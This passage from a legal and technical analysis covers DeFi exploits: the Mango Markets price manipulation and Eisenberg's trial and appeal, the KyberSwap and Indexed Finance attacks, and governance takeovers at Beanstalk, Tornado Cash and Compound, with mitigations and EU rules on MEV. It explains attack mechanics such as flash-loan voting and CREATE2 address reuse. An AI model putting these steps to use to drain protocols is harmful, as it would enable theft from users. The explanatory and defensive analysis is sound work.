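In the example the price rises 12.5-fold. If the trader holds it there for 20 minutes, a half-hour average still rises to about 8.7 times the old price, which gives lenders little protection. A 24-hour average rises by only 16 per cent, so the buyer's account could borrow about $4.1 million, less than the trader had deposited in it. But a day-long average is dangerous for lenders in a real crash, because the platform would keep treating collateral as valuable for hours after it had lost most of its worth.

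Lending less against each dollar of collateral does not help much either. If the platform lent a quarter of an account's value instead of half, the trader would have to push the price to 97 cents to borrow the same amount. A cap on the size of positions works better. With 50 million contracts instead of 500 million, the trader could borrow at most $14 million at a price of 50 cents. Subtracting the lost deposits leaves at most $4 million, from which the trader must still cover the cost of moving the price.

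### "Using the protocol as designed"

Eisenberg identified himself on Twitter four days later. He said he had been part of a team running a highly profitable trading strategy, and that he believed its actions were "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". He added that the developers might not have fully anticipated the consequences of the settings they had chosen.

Eisenberg was unusually frank that the code had allowed the trades and that the designers had not foreseen them. He thought this made the trades lawful, but neither point establishes that. Even "as designed" is a stretch for a result that he said the designers had not expected.

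By then he had negotiated with the token holders. They voted to accept the return of about $67 million and let him keep about $47 million, and they agreed not to seek a criminal investigation. Mango Labs, a company behind the platform, sued him for the $47 million in January 2023, arguing that the holders had accepted the deal under duress. His lawyers replied that the matter was settled and that the company had not explained where its figure came from, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*.

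The token holders' vote could not bind prosecutors, whatever force it had between the token holders and Eisenberg. Federal agents arrested him in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 26 December 2022, and the U.S. Department of Justice charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

### The jury's verdict

At the trial in April 2024, Eisenberg's lawyers told the jury that he had broken no law because Mango Markets had allowed the trades. Prosecutors answered that it was "clear as day" that he knew he was committing crimes, and that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal", according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*.

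Subramanian had apparently kept the defence from using expert witnesses to argue that the conduct was lawful because the platform's system permitted it, or because there were no terms of service. Inner City Press (2024) published part of an order of 19 March 2024 that lists this testimony. The list also includes testimony calling a price "artificial", which would have helped the prosecution. Courts usually leave such conclusions to the judge and jury.

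Jurors began deliberating on a Wednesday afternoon. The next day, 18 April, they found him guilty on all three counts, according to Blockworks' *Crypto trader convicted in $110M Mango Markets fraud trial*. Thirteen months later, Subramanian overturned the whole verdict, for different reasons on different counts.

### Manipulation, proved in the wrong court

Eisenberg had defended his purchases as real trades at prices anyone could see. In *Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme*, the U.S. Department of Justice called the prosecution its first "cryptocurrency open-market manipulation case". Open-market manipulation means moving a price by genuine buying or selling, without false rumours. American courts have generally required prosecutors or regulators to show that the accused could influence the price, that the price became artificial, and that he caused this intentionally.

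Some scholars doubt that manipulating prices through real trades should be an offence. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that it mostly deters itself, because the manipulator drives the price up as he buys and down as he sells. That is a fair point about someone who hopes to profit from the tokens themselves, but Eisenberg could afford to lose money on every MNGO token he bought because his gain came from loans that depended on the price.

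Subramanian readily accepted the prosecutors' account of the manipulation, which he called "a conventional tale". According to *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (Beville and Rahill, 2025), he found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to obtain loans against positions he had artificially inflated.

He overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. The US Constitution entitles a defendant to a trial in the state and district where the crime was committed, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) sets out the prosecutors' two main arguments for trying him in New York. One was that AscendEX used a contractor, HD Consulting, whose Manhattan staff had helped to identify the manipulation. The other was that an investor in Poughkeepsie, in the same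 court district, had tried to withdraw MNGO and failed because of the false price.

Neither was enough, because where a defendant can be tried depends on where he carried out the essential conduct of the offence. Detecting a manipulation is not part of committing it. The investor in Poughkeepsie had felt an effect of the crime, but Eisenberg had not done anything there. If such effects were sufficient, prosecutors could have tried him in any district where somebody used Mango Markets.

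In *Smith v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government may retry a defendant after a trial in the wrong district. Subramanian therefore vacated these two convictions without acquitting Eisenberg. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), the Justice Department then had to decide whether to bring the charges again. Puerto Rico would be the obvious place to do so, and the ordinary five-year limit for federal crimes runs until October 2027.

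The platform's code did not settle the whole legal question. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) distinguishes between what Eisenberg did on Mango Markets and what he did elsewhere. A platform's functions can affect what its users may expect from each other, but they had no bearing on his purchases on other exchanges, which the judge assessed by their effect on the wider market.

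### Why borrowing was not a false statement

As in the Peraire-Bueno case, prosecutors had to identify a material falsehood, this time one told to Mango Markets. They argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg had promised to repay when he did not intend to, and that he had presented his collateral as valuable when he knew it was not.

On the first point, Subramanian found no evidence that the platform required a promise. It had no terms of service, and the button that released the money could just as easily have had a different label. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes him: "There was just the word 'borrow.'"

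The way such platforms work partly supports this. A bank can sue a borrower who does not repay, but a DeFi lender relies on the collateral alone, and many honest users abandon their loans when the collateral loses value. Under some American mortgages, too, the bank may take the house but cannot pursue the borrower for the rest of the debt. A person who takes out such a mortgage while prepared to give up the house has not lied to anyone.

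If he rigged the valuation of the house, he may well have lied, so the second theory seems more natural. Subramanian answered that the platform measured the value of the collateral automatically, "so he didn't represent anything untrue". Eisenberg had not entered a figure himself, and the oracle reported the prices at which MNGO was actually trading.

This is in tension with the rest of the opinion, because the court treated the same price as artificial for the commodities charges and as the collateral's "actual value" for the wire-fraud charge. The two can be reconciled, since manipulation law is about how a price came about and wire fraud is about whether the defendant deceived his victim with a falsehood. But this takes a narrow view of what a person can communicate through his actions. Few people would hesitate to call someone a cheat if he put a heavy magnet under a shop's scales to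 make his scrap iron seem heavier, even if he said nothing about its weight.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Williams v. United States* (1982) supports the judge's view. A man had passed cheques between accounts at two banks to make each appear to hold money it did not have, a scheme that was circular in much the same way as Eisenberg's. The Court held that he had not made a false statement to a bank, because a cheque is an order to pay and not a statement about the account balance. Partly in response, Congress passed a broader law against bank fraud two years later. That law protects banks and similar institutions, so it did not cover Mango Markets.

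Subramanian held that on a platform with no rules about borrowing or manipulation, prosecutors needed more evidence to show that pressing a button implied something false. He did not hold that a program can never be defrauded. If Mango Markets had made users declare that they had not tried to influence the price of their collateral, prosecutors would have had a false statement to charge.

### The appeal

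Prosecutors are trying to restore the wire-fraud conviction. They filed their brief with the federal appeals court in New York on 22 December 2025 and argued that Subramanian had "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News.

They begin with the word "borrow", which he had dismissed. In plain English, they argue, it means to take something with the intention of giving it back. They add that the jury also had the Mango Markets user guide, which explained that borrowers had to pay interest and keep a "health ratio" above zero until they repaid the loan. The ratio compares the value of an account's assets with its debts.

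The guide is their best evidence. Subramanian wrote that nothing at trial showed that borrowing entailed an obligation to repay "or any other obligation for that matter", which is hard to reconcile with the guide's instruction to pay interest. Like Clarke, he had to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour, and a reasonable juror could conclude from the guide that borrowers on Mango Markets had to repay their loans.

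The defence can reply that the guide only describes what the software does. On this reading, a user accepts that others may seize his collateral if the ratio falls below zero, but he doesn't promise anybody that he will stay solvent. This is close to the argument about the slashing penalty in the Peraire-Bueno case, but it is weaker here because ordinary people know what a loan is, whereas few people outside a small trade knew what signing a block header implied.

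Prosecutors also argue that fraud needs no contract, since courts regularly uphold convictions of people who obtained investments through informal promises. They say the platform's technology makes no difference, because its algorithm was ordinary computer code, like the programs banks use to approve loans, and the people in charge of it could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

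They are right that a bank customer who lies on an online form commits fraud even if no employee ever reads it. But that customer has entered something false. The comparison shows that a person can lie to software, though not whether anyone did so in this case.

Venable reads the opinion as overturning the wire-fraud conviction for lack of venue as well as for lack of a misrepresentation. If that reading is right, a government win on misrepresentation alone would not restore the jury's verdict, although it could allow a new trial elsewhere.

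The appeals court appears not to have ruled by late November 2026. DL News overstates the acquittal when it describes it as a rare courtroom victory for supporters of "code is law". The judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated a market, left him open to a second trial for it, and acquitted him on the remaining count because prosecutors had not shown that he lied. Eisenberg was also sentenced to four years in prison in an unrelated case, after pleading guilty to possessing child sexual abuse material that investigators found when they arrested him.

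### Andean Medjedovic: charges that need no lie

In February 2025, three months before Subramanian's ruling, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment against Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian who had finished a master's degree in mathematics at 18. They accused him of taking about $65 million from two DeFi platforms, Indexed Finance in October 2021 and KyberSwap in November 2023. He too had used functions that were open to everyone, but prosecutors brought a wider set of charges, which included damaging a protected computer and attempted extortion as well as wire fraud and money laundering.

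Both exploits made a contract miscalculate. Indexed Finance ran pools that each held a basket of tokens. When a pool added a new token, its contract estimated the value of the whole pool from its holding of just one existing token. The attacker used flash loans to buy most of that token from the pool, which made the estimate far too low and let him acquire shares in the pool for a fraction of their worth. This resembles Eisenberg's scheme, except that the false valuation came from the platform's own balances rather than from outside exchanges.

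The KyberSwap exploit depended on a rounding error. KyberSwap users could offer their funds for trading within a chosen range of prices. When the price left that range, the contract was supposed to stop counting the funds as available, and to count them again when the price returned. The attacker calculated the exact trade size that would push the price just past the edge of a range without the contract subtracting the funds. When the price moved back, the contract added the funds a second time. It then overestimated how much the pool held and paid out too much in trades.

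It is even clearer for KyberSwap than for Mango Markets that the designers did not intend the exploit. KyberSwap's code failed to carry out its designers' rule for counting funds, and that failure, unlike a token's value, is not a matter of opinion. The code of Mango Markets, by contrast, did just what its designers had written.

The computer-damage charge suits such facts better than wire fraud does, because prosecutors need not prove that Medjedovic told anyone anything. The law forbids knowingly sending a command to a computer and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Prosecutors would have to prove that corrupting a contract's calculations counts as damage, and that Medjedovic lacked authorisation to cause it even though anybody may send the contract a trade. A defendant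 would surely argue that a public contract authorises every command it executes. One possible answer is that permission to trade with a contract does not include permission to break it.

The extortion charge concerns what the attacker did after taking the money. KyberSwap offered a 10 per cent reward for the return of the funds, a common arrangement after such attacks. The attacker refused and demanded complete control of the platform in exchange for returning half of the investors' lost money. Kliker.info's *Tragom kripto bjegunca*, which draws on an investigation by the news site Detektor and the Canadian broadcaster CBC, quotes the attacker as telling the investors that this was probably less than they wanted but more than they deserved. Kyle Armstrong, a former FBI agent now at the analysis firm TRM Labs, called the message a ransom note and the basis for the charge.

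The extortion charge depends partly on the argument over code. American extortion law covers property obtained by the *wrongful* use of force, threats or fear, including fear of financial loss. The attacker's offer to exchange half of the tokens for the platform was extortion if he had no right to keep them, but only a hard bargain if they were lawfully his. Eisenberg had also bargained with his victims, and prosecutors did not charge him with extortion, but he had asked to keep part of the money and had not demanded the platform itself.

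No court has yet tested these claims. Dutch authorities issued a European arrest warrant for Medjedovic on 11 December 2023 because they believed he had carried out the KyberSwap attack from a hotel in The Hague, where he had registered with a false Slovak passport. Police in Serbia arrested him the following year, and he denied the accusations. Avaz's *'Zli genije' porijeklom iz BiH* reports that he spent 105 days in detention before the High Court in Belgrade refused to extradite him. According to Kurir's *Kripto skandal decenije*, the court held that the Dutch prosecutors had supplied too little evidence of his involvement and that the alleged acts did not meet the conditions for extradition under Serbian law.

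He then disappeared again. The American charges are still allegations. Avaz reports that he has been seeking a pardon from President Trump through lobbyists in the United States.

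## Votes borrowed, disguised or bought: Beanstalk, Tornado Cash and Compound

Holders of the Mango Markets token voted to let Avraham Eisenberg keep $47 million. On many DeFi protocols, token holders can also vote to replace the protocol's code or empty its treasury. Anyone who controls the vote can therefore take the money without finding a fault in the contracts that hold it.

### How a token vote works

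People call an organisation run by such votes a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, after the fund that an attacker drained in 2016. Its members hold governance tokens, which anyone can buy, and one token usually carries one vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large DAOs on Ethereum. In half of them, smart contracts count the votes and carry out the result, usually in this order:

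1. Somebody with enough tokens submits a proposal, which contains the exact instructions that the contracts will run if it passes.
2. After a delay, the contract records how many votes each account has (a snapshot), and voting opens.
3. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and reaches the quorum, a minimum number of votes in favour.
4. An approved proposal waits in a contract called a timelock, for between one and three days in most of these DAOs.
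5. Anyone can then tell the contract to carry it out.

No official has to decide whether the proposal is sensible or honest. In the other half of the DAOs, members vote on a website and a few trusted people, who can refuse, carry out the result.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) puts typical turnout in DAO votes at about 5 per cent of the tokens in circulation. If holders usually vote with 500,000 of a DAO's 10 million tokens, someone who buys 500,001 can outvote all the regular voters combined.

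### Beanstalk: a supermajority for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a token called Bean, which its designers meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited Beans or certain other assets with the protocol received voting power, called Stalk.

Beanstalk ordinarily let anyone carry out a proposal after voting had closed. An emergency function called "emergencyCommit" let anyone do so while voting was still open, if the proposal was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of all votes. Such a rule makes sense for a project that may have to repair a dangerous fault quickly.

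*Hack Analysis* by Immunefi, a firm that runs bug bounty programmes, explains why only the emergency rule was open to flash loans. A flash loan lasts for one transaction, so a borrower had to vote on a proposal and trigger it within that transaction. The emergency rule allowed this, but under the ordinary rule voting had closed by the time a proposal could be triggered.

The Beanstalk attacker submitted a proposal and waited a day. According to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023), the proposal looked like a donation to Ukraine and hid what it would do. On 17 April 2022, in a single transaction, the attacker took flash loans of about $1 billion, deposited the money and received about 80 per cent of the votes. Still within that transaction, the attacker cast those votes, triggered the proposal, took the protocol's assets and repaid the loans.

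The 24-hour wait applied to the proposal but not to the votes. The wait was supposed to give members time to examine what they might adopt. But *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) lists the creation of the malicious contract among the steps of the final transaction. If that is right, nobody could have read the contract's code during the wait.

Beanstalk Farms (2022), the protocol's development team, reported that the attacker stole about $77 million in users' assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* estimates the attacker's profit at $76 million and the total loss at $182 million. Most of the difference appears to be Beanstalk's own tokens, which were worth little once the attacker had emptied the protocol that supported them.

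### What two-thirds of the vote costs

Let S be the value of the honest members' deposits and A the value of the attacker's. The attacker's deposit also adds to the total, so a two-thirds majority requires

A ÷ (A + S) ≥ 2/3, which means A ≥ 2S.

If honest members have deposited $100 million, an attacker needs $200 million to control the vote. An attacker who spent their own money would have a large stake in the protocol they were about to ruin. A flash-loan borrower pays only a fee on the loan, which at 0.1 per cent is $200,000.

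Raising the threshold would not help much. To reach a threshold q against an honest stake S, the attacker needs S × q ÷ (1 − q). A 90 per cent majority therefore takes nine times the honest stake, which raises the fee only to $900,000. The main constraint on the attacker is how much the lenders have available.

The project's leaders said in a summary, which The Paypers quotes, that Beanstalk had not used "a flash loan resistant measure" of the vote. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the project's auditor, Omniscia, explained the omission by saying that the code in use differed from the code it had checked, but the developers disputed this explanation.

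Token voting relies on people with many votes using them carefully because they have a lot to lose. A flash loan removes that incentive, but there are also slower ways to vote without a lasting stake. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a survey of DAO research, mentions voters who held their tokens for just one proposal. It also describes how a trader could bet on a fall in the token's price and then vote for a harmful proposal.

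### Tornado Cash: a proposal that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash mixes its users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022. Holders of its token, TORN, vote by locking their tokens in a governance contract. In May 2023 somebody proposed penalising relayers, who submit withdrawals for users, saying that some had cheated. The proposer claimed that the code used the same logic as an earlier proposal that had passed, and the holders approved the new proposal on 20 May.

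The code contained one extra function, which let the proposer delete the contract. The governance contract identified the approved proposal by its address on the blockchain and did not check whether the code there had changed. Blockchain security researcher 0xvj (2023) explains that the attacker put different code at that address by combining two methods of creating a contract.

Under the first method, CREATE, the new contract's address depends on who creates it and how many contracts that creator has already made. It does not depend on the new contract's code. Under the second, CREATE2, it depends on the creator, a number the creator chooses, and the code. The attacker could use them as follows:

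1. Use CREATE2 to make a "deployer", a contract whose only job is to create other contracts.
2. Have the deployer use CREATE to make the harmless-looking proposal.
3. After the vote, delete both contracts, which also erases the deployer's count of the contracts it has made.
4. Use CREATE2 with the same inputs to put an identical deployer back at its old address.
5. Have the new deployer make its first contract. The creator and the count are the same as before, so the address is too, but the code can be anything.

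The governance contract then ran the new code. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, reports that the attacker received 1.2 million votes, enough for a majority. No tokens backed these votes. The attacker used this majority to take TORN that other people had locked.

Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, puts the amount at 483,000 TORN, worth about $2.2 million. White estimates the damage at $1.1 million, and the security firm OpenZeppelin (2023) says the attacker sold about $750,000 worth of TORN. The estimates probably differ in part because the price of TORN fell by more than 36 per cent after the attack, so nobody could have sold the whole amount at the earlier price.

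On 21 May the attacker submitted a new proposal to undo the takeover. It passed five days later with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, and was due to take effect the next day, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). Holders had little choice but to rely on more code from the person who had just deceived them, because the attacker already had a majority of the votes. The attacker's motive is unknown. Fortune (2023) suggested that someone who had already taken much of the money would probably not care about keeping control of the votes.

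An Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 largely blocked this method by stopping contracts from deleting themselves except in the transaction that creates them. A proposal can still mislead voters if it takes part of its code from another contract that somebody can change after the vote.

### Compound: buying enough votes

Compound is a lending platform governed by holders of a token called COMP. In 2024 an investor known only as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked it three times to invest part of its treasury in goldCOMP, a vault that they had created. Pahari and colleagues give these results:

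| Proposal | Submitted | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 6 May | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 279 | 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 289 | 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The winning votes came from real tokens. Pahari and colleagues traced them to 29 accounts, whose holdings grew from 853 COMP before late March to about 682,000 by late July. More than 560,000 of these tokens came through four large exchanges. Humpy borrowed another 118,089 from Compound, as any customer with collateral could.

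Opponents had some warning in May, when Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, pointed out that one new participant already controlled 325,333 votes, most of them recently moved from the exchange Bybit. This was over 81 per cent of the 400,000 votes needed for a quorum, as Samuel Haig recounts in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*.

Even so, Proposal 289 looked certain to fail for most of the voting period, which ran from 25 to 28 July. With 34 minutes left, it had about 118,600 votes, almost exactly the total for the previous failed attempt. The group then cast 563,591 more, the last eight minutes before voting closed. This left little time to respond for opponents who had seen the proposal losing and would have had to pay a network fee to vote.

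alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, in *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, suspect that Proposal 279 was bait to find out how many votes the opposition could raise. The opposition did raise only about 55,000 more the next time, but the pattern would look the same if the group had simply bought more tokens and tried again.

Only 57 accounts voted, though some held votes that other people had delegated to them. Decentralised.co's *Humpty Dumpty Took Over a DAO* puts the circulating supply of COMP at 8.36 million, which makes the turnout about 16 per cent. That is low for a decision about $24 million, but about three times what is typical for a DAO.

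### The settlement

Two days had to pass before anyone could carry out Proposal 289. About an hour after the vote, an opponent submitted Proposal 290, which would have given a group of trusted community members control of the timelock. Voting on it would end too late to stop the transfer. But Compound takes its snapshot of voting power about 44 hours after a proposal is submitted, which for Proposal 290 would be just before the 499,000 COMP could move. The Golden Boys therefore could not have used those tokens to vote against it.

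Bryan Colligan, who led Compound's business development, offered Humpy a deal on 29 July. If Humpy cancelled Proposal 289, Compound would propose sharing 30 per cent of its reserves with holders who staked their COMP. Otherwise, Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290 and remove the group's voting power. Humpy accepted. *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the record on the voting website Tally, lists Proposal 289 as cancelled. The COMP never left the treasury, although holders had approved the transfer.

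The new plan would need its own vote, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024).

### Was Compound's vote a takeover?

Before the result, Lewellen said the group's actions would count as a governance attack if it kept trying to take funds "in clear opposition to the will of all other Compound DAO delegates". Humpy replied that talk of stealing was misleading because a contract limited what the group could do with the COMP. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports both statements and the trading firm Wintermute's objection that the DAO could not withdraw the tokens itself.

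Humpy and Wintermute described different parts of the same arrangement. According to the proposal's text, Compound's voters could permit the Golden Boys to invest or withdraw the COMP, and earnings would go back to Compound. These terms made it hard for the group to take the money. But only the Golden Boys could carry out a withdrawal, so they could keep the COMP in the vault by doing nothing.

The Golden Boys also stood to gain votes because, according to alextnetto.eth and colleagues, they could decide who voted with the tokens in the vault. Adding those 499,000 votes to the 682,000 they already had would have given them about 1.18 million, and Decentralised.co notes that fewer than a million tokens often voted on Compound's proposals. The group could have used one narrow victory, paid for partly with the treasury's own tokens, to win most later votes.

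Dennison Bertram, the head of Tally, defended the group in CoinDesk's *'Golden Boys' Move on CompoundDAO Wasn't a Governance Attack* (2024), arguing that it broke no contract and followed the DAO's rules, and that many people who could have been expected to vote no "didn't show up". Bertram was about to launch a product that rewarded people for voting, so he had a commercial reason to blame low turnout. His point is still fair, because a DAO that sells votes to anyone has little reason to object when somebody buys them.

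Supporters of this view can point to corporate takeovers, such as the investment firm KKR's purchase of the American food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco in 1988. Shareholders may buy enough votes to change how a company is run, even if its managers object. But company law restrains the buyer. In the United States, a group that acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it, and courts can examine deals between a company and its controlling shareholder.

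Humpy's group acquired about 8 per cent of the COMP in circulation through 29 accounts, then voted to put the treasury's money into its own vault. The group won the vote, so Compound's procedure allowed the transfer, but that procedure lacked the protections that make majority rule tolerable for a company's minority shareholders.

Opponents were also suspicious because of the group's record. In 2022 Humpy had gathered a large share of the votes at Balancer, a decentralised exchange that issues new tokens to pools chosen by its voters. He created pools, voted to send them new tokens, and collected the tokens. The dispute lasted from April to December and ended in a truce.

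However, the settlement offered all COMP holders a share of revenue, which they had not received before. The price of COMP rose by about 6 per cent after the news, although relief that the dispute was over may explain some of the rise.

### Ownership, knowledge and expectations

The Beanstalk attacker controlled most of the votes but had no lasting stake in the protocol. At Tornado Cash, the voters had a stake but did not know what they were approving. At Compound, the group owned or had borrowed its tokens in the ordinary way and had published what it planned to do. It violated only people's expectations, mainly that a proposal that had failed twice would fail again and that large holders would not vote to put treasury money into their own projects.

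The code allowed the outcome in all three cases. The designers of Beanstalk and Tornado Cash plainly did not intend it. Compound's designers did intend people to buy votes and win with them, so the question in that case is how much they meant to allow.

The differences would also matter to an American prosecutor, who needs a material falsehood to prove wire fraud. The Tornado Cash proposer falsely told voters that the code matched an earlier proposal. Neither the Peraire-Bueno brothers nor Eisenberg had told their victims anything so clearly false. The Beanstalk attacker also misled members by describing the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but the attacker's own votes passed it, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the description could have kept other members from reacting during the 24-hour wait.

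Compound would be the hardest case. The group did not announce how many votes it controlled, but Compound's rules did not require it to.

### Counting votes from before the vote

The simplest defence against flash loans is to count only the tokens that people held at an earlier block. A flash loan cannot add to a balance that the contract has already recorded. Compound counted votes this way, which is one reason Humpy's group had to acquire its tokens in advance.

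The snapshot also prevents defenders from adding votes. People who hear about a dangerous proposal after the snapshot cannot oppose it with newly bought tokens, and anyone who held tokens at the snapshot can still vote after selling them all.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes counting holdings over time instead of at one moment. In the simplest version, a person who holds A tokens for a time t within a counting period T receives

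A × t ÷ T votes.

If S honest votes have been in place for the whole period, an attacker who wants two-thirds of the vote needs 2S × T ÷ t tokens, where T is the length of the period and t is how long the attacker has held the tokens. With a period of one week, an attacker who buys a day before the count needs 14 times the honest stake, and no flash loan is large enough. But new members also have to wait for their full vote, and a week would hardly have slowed a group that accumulated tokens over four months.

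Other DAOs make voters lock up their tokens. On the exchange Curve, holders can lock tokens for up to four years, and they lose votes as the end of the lock approaches. Anyone who damages the protocol then has to keep tokens that are losing value. According to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, argued after the Compound vote that this was much safer than giving every token a vote.

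The argument is good against someone who wants to take the treasury and leave, but weaker against someone who earns money by voting. Balancer also gave votes in return for locked tokens, and Humpy still gained a dominant share of the votes. Locks also discourage ordinary holders, who may want to be able to sell.

Giving large holders fewer votes per token does not solve the problem either. Under quadratic voting, an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, so 10,000 tokens in one account give 100 votes. But splitting the tokens equally among n accounts multiplies the votes by √n, so 100 accounts would give 1,000 votes. *Concave is the New Linear* examines this weakness. The group at Compound used 29 accounts, which under this rule would have given it up to 5.4 times as many votes as a single account.

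### Delays and late votes

A delay between approval and execution lets users who dislike a change withdraw their deposits before it takes effect. Treasury funds cannot be withdrawn this way, so the delay protects them only if somebody can cancel the proposal. Pahari and colleagues found nine DAOs with on-chain voting that had no such delay.

Delays also slow honest repairs. If somebody finds a fault in a lending contract, a week of voting and waiting gives thieves a week to use it. Beanstalk's emergency rule was meant to avoid this delay, but it removed the protection that made the ordinary rule safe.

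Three DAOs in the study (Angle, Origin and Frax) guard against last-minute votes by extending voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. This would have helped at Compound, where the proposal passed its 400,000-vote quorum only in the final 34 minutes. Another DAO, Lido, accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day, so opponents can wait to vote until supporters can no longer respond.

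Illuvium, a gaming project, keeps votes encrypted until voting ends, so nobody can follow the count and decide not to vote because the result looks safe. It holds the vote on a separate website because the same method would be expensive on a blockchain.

Delays don't help voters who have misunderstood a proposal. A governance contract could guard against a repeat of the Tornado Cash switch by recording a fingerprint of the proposed code when voting opens and comparing it before execution. This check costs little, but it does not show whether the original code is safe, which requires an audit. An expert quoted by Fortune thought DAOs needed such audits but acknowledged that auditing every proposal is expensive and slows down voting.

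### Vetoes and guardians

A veto lets a person or committee cancel a proposal, even one that has passed. The holder is often a multisig, a wallet that acts only when enough of the people who control it sign.

Past attacks suggest that vetoes help. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 incidents. Pahari and colleagues class ten of these as attempts to win by acquiring tokens, and five of the ten failed. In all five failures, someone trusted had the power to veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. The sample is small, and a veto is useful only if its holder is paying attention. At Yuan Finance, someone could have stopped the attack but did not act.

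The drawback of a veto is that a few people can overrule everyone else. In 2021, most of the votes cast at the lending platform Venus supported a proposal that would have handed over control of its treasury, but the veto-holder cancelled it. The same power could block a reform that a majority wants for good reasons. Guardians who can only block proposals are still less dangerous than guardians who can act alone. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum, gave 4 million votes to a contract that can only vote against proposals, and later added a council with a veto.

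Beanstalk gave up automatic execution and put a multisig in charge of carrying out decisions. Compound kept its on-chain votes and added a guardian who can cancel approved proposals. Proposal 304, which added the guardian, passed in August 2024 with 1,398,783 votes in favour and none against. That was more than the combined votes for and against Proposal 289.

Pahari and colleagues name seven DAOs, including that of the exchange Uniswap, that still had all the weaknesses exploited at Compound: votes could be bought, nothing protected against late voting, and nobody had a veto. They chose their sample in May 2024, so some of the seven may have changed their rules since.

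## How financial regulators and civil courts treat transaction ordering

Prosecutors lost the wire-fraud cases against the Peraire-Bueno brothers and Avraham Eisenberg because they could not prove a lie. Market-abuse rules sometimes cover more conduct, because they also forbid distorting prices and trading on information held through a privileged position. A bot's operator can do either without lying.

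### ESMA's classification

In July 2025, ESMA published an analysis of MEV that grew out of its contribution to a European Commission report on crypto-assets. The analysis creates no rules, and ESMA asks for more evidence before anyone writes them.

ESMA classifies MEV by strategy, into arbitrage, liquidations and front-running, which includes sandwich attacks. It also classifies the same trades by the information they require. Some require only the ledger and the public mempool. Others depend on information from elsewhere, such as the price on a conventional exchange or the contents of a private transaction. ESMA compares this distinction to the one between public and private information in insider-dealing law.

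ESMA also distinguishes between strategies by their risk. A searcher who sends a sandwich as a bundle cannot be left holding the token the victim is trading, and ESMA calls this a free lunch. A trader who buys on a conventional exchange and sells on a decentralised one can lose money if the second trade fails. Trades between the two kinds of exchange are also more likely to affect the wider crypto market.

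ESMA rejects the defence that a sandwich attack on a public transaction is innocent under the information test because anyone could have seen the transaction. It names three groups that learn of trades earlier or in more detail than the public: those who run the nodes or relays that receive users' transactions, those who run the nodes that answer wallets' queries, and the companies behind trading apps. ESMA also says that whoever assembles a block has a temporary monopoly over the order of its transactions.

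The objection about information holds for private orders. It is weaker when a searcher reads the public mempool, because anyone with a node can do the same, and the searcher's main advantage is speed. In that case, the monopoly over ordering is the better objection, since the victim cannot outbid or avoid a bundle she never sees.

Besides the direct cost to users, ESMA lists higher fees, congestion, undisclosed payments to wallets and apps for their customers' orders, and distorted prices in times of stress. As evidence of price distortion, it reports that MEV revenue rose by 8,000 per cent over three days in March 2023, when a bank failure briefly pushed the token USDC below one dollar. But arbitrage is most useful at such times, so the increase alone does not show that anyone was harmed.

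### What MiCA forbids

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied in full since 30 December 2024. According to ESMA, MiCA does not directly address DeFi or mention MEV. A recital in its explanatory preamble excludes from its scope services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary".

MiCA's market-abuse articles (86 to 92) apply to any person, inside or outside the EU, who deals in a crypto-asset that is admitted to trading on a regulated platform or is the subject of an application for admission. They can therefore cover sandwich bots, even though these bots don't provide a service to anyone. The trade itself can take place elsewhere. Ether trades on regulated platforms, so an attack on somebody buying ether through Uniswap appears to be within the articles' scope. An obscure token that trades only in decentralised pools probably falls outside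 it. This gap matters because ESMA describes buyers of such tokens, who tend to set loose slippage tolerances, as favourite targets.

MiCA's ban on insider dealing covers precise, non-public information that would probably move a price significantly if it became public. For people who execute clients' orders, this includes what a client has told them about pending orders. The ban expressly extends to people who obtain inside information through their role in running the ledger, which could include a builder or validator. A builder who read a large private order and bought ahead of it would be a plausible offender, unlike a searcher who found the same order in the public mempool, where the information was already public.

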